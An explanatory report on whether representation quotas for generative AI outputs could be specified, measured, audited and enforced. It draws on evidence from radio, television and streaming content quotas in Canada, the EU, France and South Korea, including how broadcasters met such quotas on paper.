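# Can representation requirements on generative AI outputs be specified and audited?

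## What would a representation requirement on AI outputs be?

A representation requirement is a rule that a generative AI model's outputs must include given groups, cultures, languages or viewpoints in given proportions. A generative model is a program that produces text, images or other material in response to a request, called a prompt. Content quotas are a similar but older kind of rule, which set a legal minimum share of national or local-language works in a broadcaster's airtime or a streaming service's catalogue. For example, the Government of Canada's *Radio Regulations, 1986* (1986) require at least 35 percent of the popular music that commercial stations play each week to be Canadian. On French-language stations, at least 65 percent of popular vocal music must be in French.

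A similar rule for AI might require that half of the doctors a model draws be women, or that a third of the songs a chatbot recommends in Canada be Canadian. Unlike a radio station, however, a model has no playlist.

### How one prompt gives many outputs

A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) explains the process for lawyers. Training sets the model's weights, a large collection of numbers. Given a prompt, the model uses these weights to assign a probability to every token that could come next. A separate procedure, decoding, selects one of them, and the cycle repeats with the longer text. After "Harry", the most likely token may be "Potter", with some probability left for "Truman". Decoding usually involves a random draw, so one run may produce "Potter" and another "Truman" even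 though the weights haven't changed. The paper compares this to rolling a weighted die that has a 95 percent chance of landing on 3.

Image generators work differently, but their outputs vary in the same way. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) describes three stages of image generation. A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers, a core network uses them to form a compressed image, and a decoder expands it into a full picture. In the common "diffusion" design, the core network starts from random noise and removes it step by step, so different noise gives a different picture. If the encoder links "doctor" mainly with men, most pictures of doctors will show men whatever the noise.

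A model's content is therefore a set of probabilities. An observer sees it through the output distribution, which is the share of each category among many outputs from the same prompt or set of prompts. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) gives the basic method, which is to fix the prompt and settings, run the model many times, sort the responses into categories and count them. People who build products on these models already work this way, because a single output can mislead them. One person interviewed for *Beyond One Output* (2026) had recruited her husband and a graduate student to run prompts by hand hundreds of times.

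A model can meet a target for the share of women in its pictures and still show many users only men. Suppose the target is fifty-fifty, and the model draws a woman in exactly half of its pictures of "a doctor". If each picture is independent of the others, a user who asks six times has a one in 64 chance of seeing six men. Among a million such users, more than 15,000 would see only men.

The spread of outputs can also be very narrow. Some decoding procedures always take the likeliest token, which in principle produces the same text every time, so all outputs for a given prompt fall into one category. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found something close to this even with random decoding. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, returned 42 in 78 percent of 200 calls asking for a random whole number from 1 to 100.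 When asked to choose A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent, it chose A every time, yet it stated the 70–30 split correctly when asked to describe the distribution. A quota written into the model's instructions could fail in the same way.

Training can reduce the gap. In *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026), a small model gave heads a probability of 0.678 for a coin whose stated chance of heads was 0.005, and training lowered this to 0.041. Researchers still dispute how uniform models are in open-ended writing. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a well-known claim that models give strikingly similar answers to requests such as "Write a metaphor involving time". It found the evidence weaker than originally argued and showed that changing the prompt reliably increases variety.

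Most people also never use the model directly. Lemley and Cooper point out that products such as ChatGPT and Claude add software to the model that may process the prompt or filter the output. The public therefore sees the distribution of outputs from the whole product.

### Three meanings of representation

In its most familiar sense, a representation requirement governs who is depicted, meaning the apparent gender, ethnicity or age of the people in a picture or a story. A rule of this kind might read, "When a prompt names an occupation and leaves gender open, women must make up 45 to 55 percent of the people shown." Such a prompt is underspecified because it leaves open the attribute the rule counts. Models produce very different results from underspecified prompts. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 faces from each of eight image models,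 using a prompt that asked only for a photorealistic portrait of a person. By their classifier's count, the share of women ranged from 3 percent in one model to 95 percent in another. Age varied less between models, and in six of the eight, more than 80 percent of the faces fell in the 20–39 group.

Representation can also mean whose culture or language appears. A rule for this could borrow directly from radio quotas: "When a user in Canada asks for music and names no country, 35 percent of the songs recommended must be Canadian selections." Songs suit such a rule because they come with credits that can be checked. A recipe, a wedding scene or a bedtime story has no such credits, and scholars disagree about what would make it belong to one culture or another. *Towards a Multidisciplinary Vision for Culturally Inclusive Generative AI* (Biega, Born and colleagues, 2025), the report of a 2025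 research seminar, stresses how hard culture is to define and measure. Language is easier to identify, but it is awkward to set a quota for. Someone who writes in English generally wants an answer in English, so the mix of languages in a chatbot's output largely follows that of its users.

A requirement could also cover the viewpoints a model voices. Canada's radio rules again supply a precedent, since during an election period a station must allocate partisan airtime "on an equitable basis" to all accredited parties and rival candidates. An AI version might read, "During an election period, an answer about a disputed policy must give the position of each accredited party equal space." Unlike a portrait of one person, a single answer can satisfy this rule, because it can set out five positions. But when a model gives only one opinion at a time, balance is again possible only across many answers.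 Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o descriptions of imaginary survey respondents and put the same opinion question to each of them 50 times. For 57 percent of respondent-question pairs, all 50 answers were the same.

A developer could satisfy one of these rules and make no progress on the others. For example, a model might show women in half of its pictures of doctors but set every picture in an American hospital.

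### Schedule, catalogue and output

Content quotas depend on records that broadcasting produces anyway. A station broadcasts the same schedule to every listener, and a week of it contains a definite number of songs. The Government of Canada's regulations define a musical selection as at least a minute of uninterrupted music. To count as Canadian, a selection must generally meet at least two conditions on a checklist covering who performed it, who wrote the music and lyrics, and where the performance took place. Stations must keep a programme log and a recording of everything they broadcast for four weeks. On request, they must give the regulator a list of the songs in order, marking the Canadian ones and stating the language of each. Television stations file detailed logs every month. The Canadian Association of Broadcasters (CAB, 2025) wants to abolish those logs as red tape but acknowledges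 that they are the main way of checking compliance with the quota.

For streaming services, regulators had to count titles instead of hours. European Union law reserves a majority of a television channel's transmission time for European works, and it requires at least 30 percent European works in an on-demand catalogue. The European Commission's *Guidelines pursuant to Article 13(7) of the Audiovisual Media Services Directive* (2020) explain that hours suit a channel, where one programme takes the place of another, while titles suit a catalogue, where an extra film displaces nothing. The Commission therefore recommends counting titles, with one season of a series as one title, and applying the 30 percent to each national catalogue separately. Although a catalogue can be listed in full on any given day, its share of European works can shift as titles come and go, so each member state may choose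 between checking the share at every moment and checking an average.

Nobody can do that for a model, because its outputs don't exist until users request them. The share of any category depends on the requests as much as on the model. Kolors, a Chinese image generator in the audit by Wei and colleagues, produced 46.2 percent women from the English prompt and 0.3 percent from a gender-neutral prompt in Chinese. The same model would produce about 23 percent women overall if half its requests were in each language, and about 5 percent if nine in ten were in Chinese.

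Most of the outputs are also private. A regulator can listen to a radio broadcast, but a chatbot conversation reaches one person, and usually only the developer has another record of it. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) notes that outside researchers lack vetted access to the outputs of chat products, so they have to send queries themselves, and that developers update these systems between named versions without telling the public. Test queries are an imperfect substitute for real ones. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) cites evidence that the same prompt can produce different responses in a bare model and a real user's session, because chatbots personalise their answers.

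Giving outsiders access to real conversations creates its own problems. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) used invented questions, and it notes that collecting transcripts from people in sensitive legal situations, such as immigration cases, would expose them to further risk. These risks can be partly reduced. According to *CLIOPATRA* (2026), the developer Anthropic presented a pilot in August 2026 that lets outside researchers run studies on usage data from its model Claude and publishes summaries of groups of conversations. The same paper argues that wider access gives attackers a motive to plant conversations designed to leak other users' information.

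Even a regulator with access to every conversation would have to decide which outputs count toward the total from which a share is calculated. Answers to requests for computer code depict nobody, and a request for "my grandmother at her eightieth birthday" specifies gender and age in advance. If the regulator excludes all such cases, the total depends on where it draws the line, whereas a week of radio has a total before anyone applies a rule. The regulator may be able to overcome this problem by declaring a fixed list of prompts to be the "catalogue", much as the Commission declared a season of television to be one title. The rule would then govern the answers to that list, which may differ from what people actually receive.

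### Why people want such rules and why others object

*A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) opens with an imagined schoolchild who asks an AI system for "a lawyer" and gets a white man six times in a row. The worry is that the images shape her idea of who can be a lawyer. Smith and colleagues cite user studies in which skewed images changed people's beliefs about the real make-up of groups. They also report a model that exaggerated an imbalance in its training data. Women were about 25 percent of the engineers in the data and about 10 percent of those in the output.

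The cultural complaint is about omission as well as stereotypes. Biega and colleagues describe models that often leave out non-Western knowledge and handle culturally significant material less well when it comes from outside the West. *Global AI Cultures*, an opinion article in *Communications of the ACM*, attributes the dominance of English to training data from the internet, where English and Anglo-American material is most common. For people who hold this view, a minimum share is a familiar remedy for a market that one culture dominates.

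Some of the opposition is about accuracy. Mucher and colleagues note that only five percent of lawyers in the United States are Black, and ask whether a model should reflect that figure or present a more equal future. A five percent target reproduces past exclusion, while a higher one misrepresents the profession as it is. They leave the choice to schools and other institutions. Their results also show how much a finding of misrepresentation depends on the population used for comparison. Measured against US census data, Google's Imagen 4 Fast showed too many white people in occupational portraits, while Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo showed too few white people overall and too many Asian chief executives. Stable Diffusion's share of Asian faces would seem much less disproportionate if compared with the world's population.

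Free expression is another ground. Mucher and colleagues warn that a public body in the United States that required AI companies to meet demographic targets could be compelling them to speak. The Supreme Court has also called racial balancing "patently unconstitutional".

Others object on behalf of the user. CAB (2025) complained that Canadian music quotas push stations to play songs their audiences want less. The association represents the companies subject to the quotas, but listeners have shown some of the same reluctance. In an Ipsos survey for the Canadian regulator, 68 percent said that future rules for music streaming should not interfere with people's ability to choose what they want, though 53 percent agreed that streaming services should have to support Canadian broadcasting. The objection is stronger against an AI rule that would alter answers to explicit requests than against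 one that covers only underspecified prompts, because under the second rule a user who wants a male doctor can ask for one.

### Four tests for a rule

Whether a country could make such a rule work depends on four separate tests. This is a factual question, distinct from the political question of whether it should adopt one.

*Specifying* a requirement means writing it so that two people judging the same outputs would reach the same verdict. The rule has to name the categories, the prompts it covers, the target distribution (the shares the outputs should have) and the distance from the target that counts as failure. Smith and colleagues find that many studies of image models name an ideal and report how far a model falls from it without saying how far is too far. Naming the target is feasible, since the system in *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) treats it as an explicit input that users can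 inspect and log. Canada's election rule would fail a strict test of specification because it attaches no number to "equitable", yet it binds every radio licensee.

*Measuring* means estimating the shares closely enough to tell compliance from failure. If a model's true share of women is 50 percent, a sample of 100 pictures, the number Mucher and colleagues drew for each prompt, will usually show anything from 40 to 60 percent by chance, which is too imprecise for a rule that allows 45 to 55. With 1,000 pictures, the range narrows to about 47 to 53. Label error, the mistakes a person or a classifier makes when sorting outputs into categories, adds to this uncertainty.

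An *audit* is a check of whether outputs meet a stated standard, carried out by someone other than the team that built the system. A developer may measure its own model well but give outsiders no way to confirm the result. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes that no single actor sees everything. Internal teams have the deepest technical access, while outside researchers and users often notice behaviour that never appears in controlled tests.

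*Enforcing* requires a party the law can reach and a penalty that gives it reason to comply. The regulator that counts a radio station's songs also issues its licence. Some AI developers are in a comparable position, because they run the model themselves and every output passes through their servers. Others release the weights for anyone to download. A user can then run the model at home and choose the decoding procedure, without the outputs passing through any company's servers.

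## What did content quotas achieve on radio, television and streaming?

Canada has required its radio stations to play Canadian music since 1971, and many countries have similar rules. *Faddists, enthusiasts and Canadian divas* (Richardson and Wilkie, 2013) lists requirements that range from 20 percent local music in New Zealand to 80 percent in Nigeria. A quota may change how much of the required content broadcasters offer, how much of it people hear or watch (exposure), how much of it gets made, and how varied it is. The law fixes only the amount offered, and the rest depends on how stations, audiences and artists respond.

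### Why airtime rises more than listening

The economist Martin Richardson modelled that response for two competing radio stations. *Cultural quotas in broadcasting I* (2004) sets out the model, and *Cultural quotas in broadcasting II* (2004) applies it to quotas.

The model places stations on a line from 0 (only local music) to 1 (only international music). Listeners' favourite mixes are evenly spaced along the line, and listeners can combine stations to get the mix they want. For example, if one station plays 80 percent local music and another plays 30 percent, someone who wants half and half can spend 40 percent of their listening time on the first and 60 percent on the second.

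A listener's satisfaction is v − t(m − s)² − A. Here v is the value of a perfect mix without advertising, s is the listener's preferred share of international music, and m is the share they hear. The number t measures how much a mismatch bothers them, and A is the amount of advertising they hear.

Advertising pays for the stations but annoys listeners. Two stations with similar music must keep their advertising low because listeners can easily switch, so each has a reason to play different music from its rival. Each also has a reason to move towards the middle, where it can win some of the other's audience. Without a quota, these incentives balance when one station plays 95 percent local music and the other plays 5 percent, and half of all the music people hear is then local.

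Now suppose a regulator requires at least 28 percent local music on both stations. The international station must raise its share from 5 to 28 percent. The local station already complies, but it drops its last international songs to stay distinct from its rival. Local music's share of airtime rises from 50 to 64 percent. Its share of listening rises only to about 58 percent, because the international station is now closer to the middle and takes listeners from the local one. The table uses Richardson's results to show this case and a much stricter quota.

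| Quota | Local music on the local station | Local music on the international station | Local share of airtime | Local share of listening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 5% | 50% | 50% |
| 28% | 100% | 28% | 64% | 58% |
| 62% | 100% | 62% | 81% | 74% |

In this model, quotas meant to protect cultural diversity also make the stations more alike, which leaves listeners with less choice between them. The gap between the stations' local shares is 90 percentage points without a quota, 72 points with the 28 percent quota and 38 points with the 62 percent quota.

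Listeners as a group still gain at first, because similar stations compete by cutting advertising, and they are best off with a quota of about 62 percent. Stations and advertisers lose more than listeners gain, so total welfare falls as the quota rises. A quota can raise total welfare if hearing local music has a wider benefit that listeners ignore when they choose a station, such as keeping a culture alive. Richardson adds this benefit to the model as a number. When it is high enough, a stricter quota is always better, and at intermediate values the best quota lies between none and the strictest possible. The case for a quota therefore depends on the size of this benefit, which the model offers no way to estimate.

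Richardson also considers a public station that carries no advertising and plays only local music. The station raises local listening to 58 percent, as the 28 percent quota does, but local music fills 58 percent of airtime instead of the 64 percent under the quota. Which policy is better depends on what the station costs to run.

Richardson's results rest on some strong assumptions, including that everyone keeps listening whatever the stations play. He notes that if people could switch off, a quota would drive away some of those who most prefer international music. His welfare results also depend on how he models advertising, although he considers the loss of variety a more robust result.

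Quotas can also reduce variety by changing which genres stations play. Richardson and Wilkie describe a 2010 model by the economist Perona in which each listener follows one genre. A quota makes the mix within each genre less appealing, so stations must give their main genres more airtime to keep people listening. They make room by dropping the least popular genres.

### How a quota can help new artists and change what they play

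Richardson's two-station model takes the supply of music as given. Richardson and Wilkie add the bands and the record companies that sign them. Some buyers in their model, the "faddists", want only established acts, foreign or domestic. Others, the "enthusiasts", buy records by new domestic bands. A record company signs new bands and earns its real profit in the following period, from those that succeed.

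A quota that limits foreign music works through this model in several steps:

1. Stations give the freed airtime to established domestic acts.
2. Those acts sell more records, so success becomes more profitable.
3. Record companies sign more new bands in the hope of finding the next success.
4. Some of the new bands succeed, which adds to the stock of established domestic acts.

A content quota can leave people better off because record companies would otherwise sign too few bands. A company considers its own profit from a new band but ignores the pleasure listeners get from greater variety. Richardson and Wilkie show that a mild quota, one that only just forces stations to change what they play, raises total welfare. A subsidy for signing new bands would address the problem more directly.

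The same process also distorts what musicians produce. A uniform quota changes nothing in genres where domestic acts already fill most of the airtime. It matters most where foreign acts dominate, so new bands enter those genres, and domestic music comes to sound more like international music on average. The title's "Canadian divas" are singers such as Celine Dion and Shania Twain, whom the paper describes as essentially indistinguishable from American singers. A nationality quota can therefore increase the number of local artists while making local music less distinctive.

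Some countries try to help newcomers with a second quota inside the first. In France, for example, at least half of the required French-language music must come from new artists. Richardson and Wilkie find that such a rule does not encourage record companies to sign new bands, because all the new bands get more airtime together and take sales from one another. Listeners also hear a mix they like less, so they listen to the radio less.

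The economists derived both this pessimistic result and the optimistic one about mild quotas by assuming that a single record company controls each genre. They expect that competing companies would sign more bands even without a quota, which would reduce or eliminate the quota's benefit. Neither they nor Richardson tested their models against data.

### Popular music in 22 countries

The most ambitious empirical study, Ferreira and Waldfogel's *Pop Internationalism* (2010), uses pop charts from 22 countries between 1960 and 2007, with about 1.2 million entries, and identifies the nationality of nearly all the artists. Charts give ranks, not sales, so Ferreira and Waldfogel assumed that a song at number five sold one-fifth as much as the song at number one. They used this assumption to estimate domestic artists' share of the market in each country and year.

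Four of the countries had airplay quotas: Australia, Canada, France and New Zealand. Ferreira and Waldfogel tested whether domestic artists' share of the market rose when quotas did. They controlled for permanent differences between countries, changes common to all countries in a given year, local MTV channels and internet use. Raising the quota from zero to 40 percent, the French level, was associated with an increase of about 80 percent in the domestic share, which would take a country from 30 percent to about 54 percent.

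Two further tests support this result. If quotas had just coincided with a general revival of national culture, domestic films should have gained as well, but the economists found no such gain. They also checked whether quotas were associated with the domestic music share five years earlier, which would suggest that the rise began before the quotas. The association was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Internet use failed the same test, so the study provides stronger evidence for an effect of quotas than for an effect of the internet.

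The study's result is still uncertain. Its 680 observations, one for each country and year, include only four countries with quotas, so a few unusual events in those countries could have produced the result. The study also does not control for subsidies, which governments often introduced or expanded along with quotas. If a country pays for recordings and also makes stations play them, the estimated effect of the quota includes the effect of the subsidy.

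Some of the study's charts combine sales with radio airplay, so a quota that forces stations to play more domestic songs can raise the domestic share of those charts even if sales of domestic songs do not rise. To that extent, the study measures how much domestic music stations play as well as how audiences respond.

Ferreira and Waldfogel also found that after a country introduced a quota, its music gained about 39 percent in foreign markets, where the quota did not apply. The additional gain at home was similar in size, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The foreign gain is evidence against the fear that quotas only promote songs nobody wants, but it also weakens the claim that airplay rules caused the rise at home. For example, better recordings, public funding or a good generation of artists could have made French songs more popular in both Belgium and France.

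Domestic music also gained in countries without quotas, including Sweden and Brazil. Across the countries studied, its share rose from less than half in the 1980s to almost 70 percent in 2007. In 2003–2007, domestic artists had 59 percent of the market in Sweden, which had no quota, and 13 percent in Australia, which had one. Australia shares a language with the United States and Britain, so its lower share does not show that its quota failed. Still, the comparison shows that a quota is only one influence on what people listen to, and often not the largest.

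The working paper abstract of Ferreira and Waldfogel's *Pop Internationalism* suggests that quotas may explain part of the rise in domestic music. The abstract of the 2013 journal version does not mention quotas.

### South Korea's screen quota

Supporters of film quotas often point to South Korea, whose cinemas have had to show Korean films on a minimum number of days since the 1960s. From the mid-1980s the minimum was 146 days a year, which officials could reduce to 106. In July 2006 the government cut it to 73 days to open the way for a trade agreement with the United States.

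Korean films' share of admissions has not closely followed the quota. Under the higher quota, their share was only about 16 percent in 1993 but more than 60 percent in 2006. It fell to about 42 percent in 2008, which seemed to confirm the fears of film-makers who had protested against the cut in the quota. By 2013 it was back near 60 percent, with the lower quota still in place.

Several other things changed at the same time. In the 1990s a court ended the censorship of films before release, large companies and investment funds financed production, and multiplex cinemas spread. The state also expanded its financial support for film. The drop after 2006 followed a boom in which producers made more films than the market could absorb.

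The quota may have mattered most when the Korean film industry was weak, because it required cinemas to show Korean films. By 2006, audiences were choosing Korean films more often than not, so many cinemas probably exceeded the minimum without trying, and cutting the quota would have changed little. Because this is a single country where many things changed at once, there is no reliable way to separate the quota's effect from the others.

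### European works on streaming services

Much more detailed figures are available on the European Union's 30 percent quota for on-demand catalogues, mostly from the European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body that collects data on film and television.

On average, streaming services offer roughly the 30 percent share of European works that EU law requires. Grece and Tran, in *Promotion of European works*, counted films and television seasons in February 2025 and found that European works made up 32 percent of the titles in subscription catalogues and 36 percent in free ones. But the share varied widely, and about 530 of some 1,170 catalogues had 30 percent or less. Not all of these necessarily broke the law, because EU rules exempt small services and some specialised ones. The count also assigns each work to a single country, which simplifies the treatment of co-productions.

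These figures do not isolate the quota's effect. The quota applies in every EU member state, so none can serve as a comparison group, and services also had commercial reasons to buy European titles.

Exposure is harder to measure because streaming companies hold the viewing data. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *TV and SVOD series get more viewing time on SVOD* (2025) used outside estimates of viewing on Netflix, Prime Video, Disney+ and HBO Max in nine EU countries from January to September 2024. European works, including British ones, accounted for 25 percent of viewing time. American works accounted for 61 percent, according to informitv's *Fiction dominates online video viewing* (2025), which reported on the same study.

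At first sight, then, European works are less popular than their place in the catalogue would suggest. Grece and Tran found almost no such gap when they looked at films and series separately:

| | Share of titles | Share of viewing time |
|---|---|---|
| European films, among all films | 32% | 32% |
| European series, among all series | 23% | 24% |

Both findings can be true because films dominate the catalogue and series dominate viewing. A season counts as one title, like a film, but takes much longer to watch. Grece (2025) found in *Film and TV content in TVOD, SVOD and FOD catalogues* that films made up 72 percent of the titles on global subscription services. But films attracted only 22 percent of viewing time in the nine-country study. If those proportions hold for the four services, European works would be about 30 percent of the titles and 26 percent of the viewing, even though their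 share of viewing matches their share of titles within each format.

A service can therefore meet the quota with films while its viewers mostly watch American series. A regulator that counted episodes or hours would find a lower European share in the same catalogue.

The category "European" also combines a country's own works with those from other European countries, although national works draw more viewing relative to their share of the catalogue. In the sample, national films were 7 percent of film titles but 11 percent of film viewing, while films from other EU countries were 16 percent of titles and 11 percent of viewing. The pattern for series was similar. The quota counts national and other European works equally, so a service in Spain can meet it with Danish films.

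Many services rely on imports. Grece found that only 21 percent of the European works on offer across the EU were from the viewer's own country. In Malta and Slovenia, the national share of EU works rounded to zero. The quota does little to guarantee that viewers in small countries are offered works from their own country.

European works are better represented across the EU as a whole than in individual catalogues. Of the almost 200,000 different titles available somewhere in the EU in June 2025, 46 percent were European. When Grece counted each title once for every catalogue that carried it, the European share fell to 32 percent. By his figures, the average EU title appeared in about eight catalogues and the average American title in about 19. Many European works are therefore unavailable to most Europeans on the services they pay for.

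A catalogue quota counts every qualifying title equally, however little it is promoted or watched. In the nine-country study, fewer than 0.1 percent of titles accounted for about 14 percent of viewing time. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Big screen successes draw 11 times more streaming viewing time than low-admission films* (2026) found that films commissioned by the streaming services made up 6 percent of the titles measured but almost a quarter of viewing time. Services have good reason to promote the films they paid to make.

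Comparisons over time are less certain. An earlier edition of the viewing study, covering 2022 and 2023, put the European share at 30 percent, according to Digital TV News' *30% of EU SVOD viewing time goes to content from the EU*. The Observatory changed its supplier of viewing data between the two editions, so at least some of the fall from 30 to 25 percent may come from the method.

Spending on original European content reached €24.7 billion in 2025, up 80 percent in ten years, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Original European content spending reaches EUR 24.7 billion in 2025* (2026). Annual growth slowed from 17 percent in 2022 to 4 percent in 2025. The catalogue quota is unlikely to explain most of the ten-year increase. Services can meet it with old films, whereas competition for subscribers, public subsidies and national rules that oblige services to invest all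 increase spending on new ones. Streaming companies also made only 14 percent of European drama titles in 2024, according to Broadcast's *Netflix, Prime Video, Disney+ and others accounted for 14% of European drama*.

### Changes to the streaming rules in 2025 and 2026

The EU is now reconsidering its directive. The European Commission must evaluate it by 19 December 2026. A consultation document published by The Good Lobby (2025) lists the promotion of European works among the subjects to cover. In July, the Media Board (2026), which brings together national media regulators, called for a revision. On 23 November, the Commission postponed its revision to the first quarter of 2027, according to Satellifacts' *Directive SMA* (2026).

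The Society of Audiovisual Authors, which represents screenwriters and directors, wants to raise the quota, exclude some types of programme from the count, and require services to make European works prominent and easy to find. In *From 1989 Television Without Frontiers to 2026 AVMS Directive* (2026), the society asks whether the 30 percent minimum now works as a maximum. The averages close to 30 percent are consistent with that worry but do not prove it, since catalogues might have had a similar share of European works without any rule.

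Quebec has gone further towards regulating what people find. Its law on French-language cultural content, introduced as Bill 109 in May 2025, covers services that offer music, video and audiobooks, as well as the menus of connected televisions. It gives Quebecers a right to discover and access original French-language works. The government can set the quantity or proportion of such works that a service must offer, which the law leaves to later regulations, and can also regulate how visible they are. Rules on visibility address a weakness of the European quota, under which a title can count in full even if no viewer ever comes across it, but they cannot make people watch or listen.

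## How were content quotas met on paper but not in purpose?

A content quota has to set a number for something a regulator can count, such as plays, titles or feet of film. Lawmakers usually want people to hear local music, or want a local industry to make good films, and those goals are harder to measure. A company that dislikes the quota will look for the cheapest way to reach the required number, which may do little for the goals.

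Broadcasters and film distributors have met quotas by scheduling required content when few people were listening, repeating a handful of titles, commissioning cheap filler and exploiting the definition of what counts. Most of this was legal. Regulators usually responded by adding conditions. AI developers subject to a representation requirement would have similar options.

### Moving songs to hours when few people listen

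France's radio quota began as a response to audience research. In 1989 the station Fun Radio started asking panels of listeners which songs they liked, and its rivals copied the method. According to *L’exposition des musiques actuelles par les radios musicales privées* (2013), a report by the CSA, the French broadcasting regulator at the time, the panels rejected most songs in French, which fell to between 5 and 10 percent of what these stations played. A 1994 law imposed the 40 percent quota from 1996, including the share reserved for new artists and new releases.

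The law applied the quota only to hours with a significant audience, which the regulator defined as 6:30 to 22:30 every day. This left some quiet hours inside the quota, especially early on weekend mornings. *Mission « flash » sur les quotas de chansons francophones applicables aux radios privées* (Provendier and Victory, 2019), a review by two members of the French parliament, reports that some stations once broadcast sixty French songs in a row early in the morning. Stations could also play short extracts, because a song counted toward the quota after one minute.

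From 2012 the French regulator, the CSA, started the weekend quota at 8:00 and required at least two minutes of a song, or the whole song if it was shorter. The CSA counted 6,202 plays on Fun Radio in November 2011, 33 percent of them French, and 5,583 in January 2013, 36 percent of them French. The number of French plays barely changed, but each now had to last longer.

Stations could still play French-language music mainly in the quieter parts of the day. Kyle and Niu (2017), in *Strategic responses to cultural quotas*, looked for this in a log of 11.5 million plays by 34 major French stations between January 2013 and April 2016. They combined the log with estimates of each station's audience for every quarter-hour. The average quarter-hour contained 3.1 minutes of French-language music, 6.8 minutes of English-language music and 5.2 minutes of talk and advertising.

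When the quota applied, stations played about 1.4 or 1.6 minutes more French-language music per quarter hour than at other times, depending on the calculation. The quota clearly affected what stations played, but this comparison may overstate how much French music it added. The hours outside the quota are mostly at night, when a station might choose different music anyway. Stations also had a reason to move French songs from the night to the day, when they counted toward the quota. Nights would then have less French music than they would without a quota, widening the difference.

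Kyle and Niu then estimated that when the audience grew to about 2.7 times its size, stations played 0.28 fewer minutes of French-language music per quarter hour and 0.20 fewer minutes of English-language music. Stations filled the time with talk and advertising, which are worth more when many people are listening. Because stations played less French music to begin with, it fell by a larger percentage, about 10 percent compared with 3 percent for English.

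The shift is small in absolute terms. For a station with the average mix, French songs would fall from about 31 percent to 30 percent of the music in the two languages.

French songs and small audiences could also go together because listeners switch off when French songs come on. To rule this out, the economists predicted each station's audience using only the hour, the type of day and the month. People tend to listen on the way to work regardless of what is playing, so these predictions do not depend on the songs. The method assumes that the time of day affects the music only through the size of the audience, which is doubtful at breakfast, for example, when stations may want more talk or a different mood.

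The economists also worked out how many listeners French music would have reached if each station had played exactly its required share in every quarter-hour. Private stations fell well short of this number, while public stations, which depend less on advertising, exceeded it. But most stations in the study did not fully meet their quotas, so part of the private stations' shortfall came from playing too little French music overall.

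Private stations had a commercial reason to behave this way. Stations that gained listeners over the period cut French music at busy times somewhat more than stations that lost listeners, but this does not show that the cuts caused the gains.

More recent figures suggest that French songs reach a good share of the audience overall. *La diversité musicale en radio* (2025), published by France's national music centre (CNM), covers 65 stations in 2024. French-language songs made up 35 percent of plays but 41 percent of "contacts", which weight each play by the number of people listening. They made up 38 percent of plays both from 6:00 to 9:00 and from 6:00 to 22:30, and 30 percent at night. These totals combine stations with very different quotas, so some stations could still be shifting French songs to hours with fewer listeners. The figures also show that a regulator with audience data could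 measure exposure as well as plays.

The period used to calculate the average also matters. Belgium's broadcasting regulator, the CSA (2020), checked a station that had promised 30 percent French-language music. The station declared that it had reached exactly 30 percent in 2019, but the share on a sample day was 13.8 percent. The station replied that the day was unrepresentative because it included a foreign-language programme and several hours of hard rock. A one-day sample cannot show whether the annual figure was true.

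France has since loosened its radio quota rules. Under the 2021 rules reproduced in CNM's *La radio en 2024* (2025), the regulator generally judges compliance on a three-month average. Weekend quota hours now start at 6:30 on Saturdays and 7:00 on Sundays, so some of the quiet hours excluded in 2012 count again.

### Filling a quota with ten songs

Under a quota on plays, the hundredth play of a hit counts as much as the first play of an unknown song. A 2014 report for the French culture ministry found that stations repeated French songs more often than foreign ones. According to Provendier and Victory, some stations met 75 percent of their quota with only ten songs.

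A quota can encourage repetition. In the model mentioned earlier, from *How Broadcasting Quotas Harm Program Diversity* (Perona, 2010), stations respond to a quota by dropping their least popular genres. Each genre has one domestic song and one foreign song, and its fans tune in only if the station plays enough of that genre. Listeners tire of hearing the same song, so a mix of the two satisfies them with fewer plays than either song alone.

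Suppose a station has time for T plays and needs m plays to keep the fans of one genre. It can serve T/m genres, starting with the most popular. A domestic-content quota makes the mix of domestic and foreign songs less appealing, so m rises and the station serves fewer genres. Domestic music gets more airtime through repeats in the popular genres, but the station plays fewer different domestic songs.

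The size of this effect depends on how far the quota pushes the station from what listeners want. In Perona's worked example, listeners are happiest with equal amounts of domestic and foreign music. His formula gives the following results:

| Minimum domestic share | Genres served, compared with no quota |
|---|---|
| 50% | No change |
| 60% | 1% fewer |
| 80% | 10% fewer |
| 100% | 50% fewer |

A moderate quota therefore does little damage unless listeners strongly prefer foreign music. The model also assumes that each genre has only one domestic song, so a station cannot replace the tenth play of a French rap song with a different one. This makes the model better at explaining why genres disappear than why a station with many French songs to choose from would rely on ten.

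To support the model, Perona cites research by Ranaivoson showing that the average song on French radio was played 3.3 times a week in 1997 and 6.6 times in 2005. He infers that the number of French titles fell. The quota may have contributed, but it cannot be the only cause of repetition. The French CSA reports that after stations adopted listener panels in 1989, their playlists shrank from about a hundred songs to between 20 and 40. That was several years before the quota.

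In 2016 France decided not to count some of the repeats towards the quota. Under the wording that a parliamentary committee adopted that March, if a station's ten most-played French-language songs account for more than half of its French-language plays, the plays above that half do not count (Assemblée nationale, *Amendement n° AC390*, 2016).

Suppose a station plays 1,000 songs in a month, 400 of them French, and ten hits account for 300 of those 400 plays. The hits can make up at most half of the French plays, or 200, so the other 100 no longer count toward the quota. If those 100 plays stay in the station's total, its French share drops from 40 to 30 percent. The station may keep repeating the hits, but it must play more of other French songs to make up the difference.

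An earlier proposal in the Assemblée nationale for the same threshold argued that stations had popular French artists to choose from. Artists singing in French had recorded 15 of the 20 best-selling albums of 2014.

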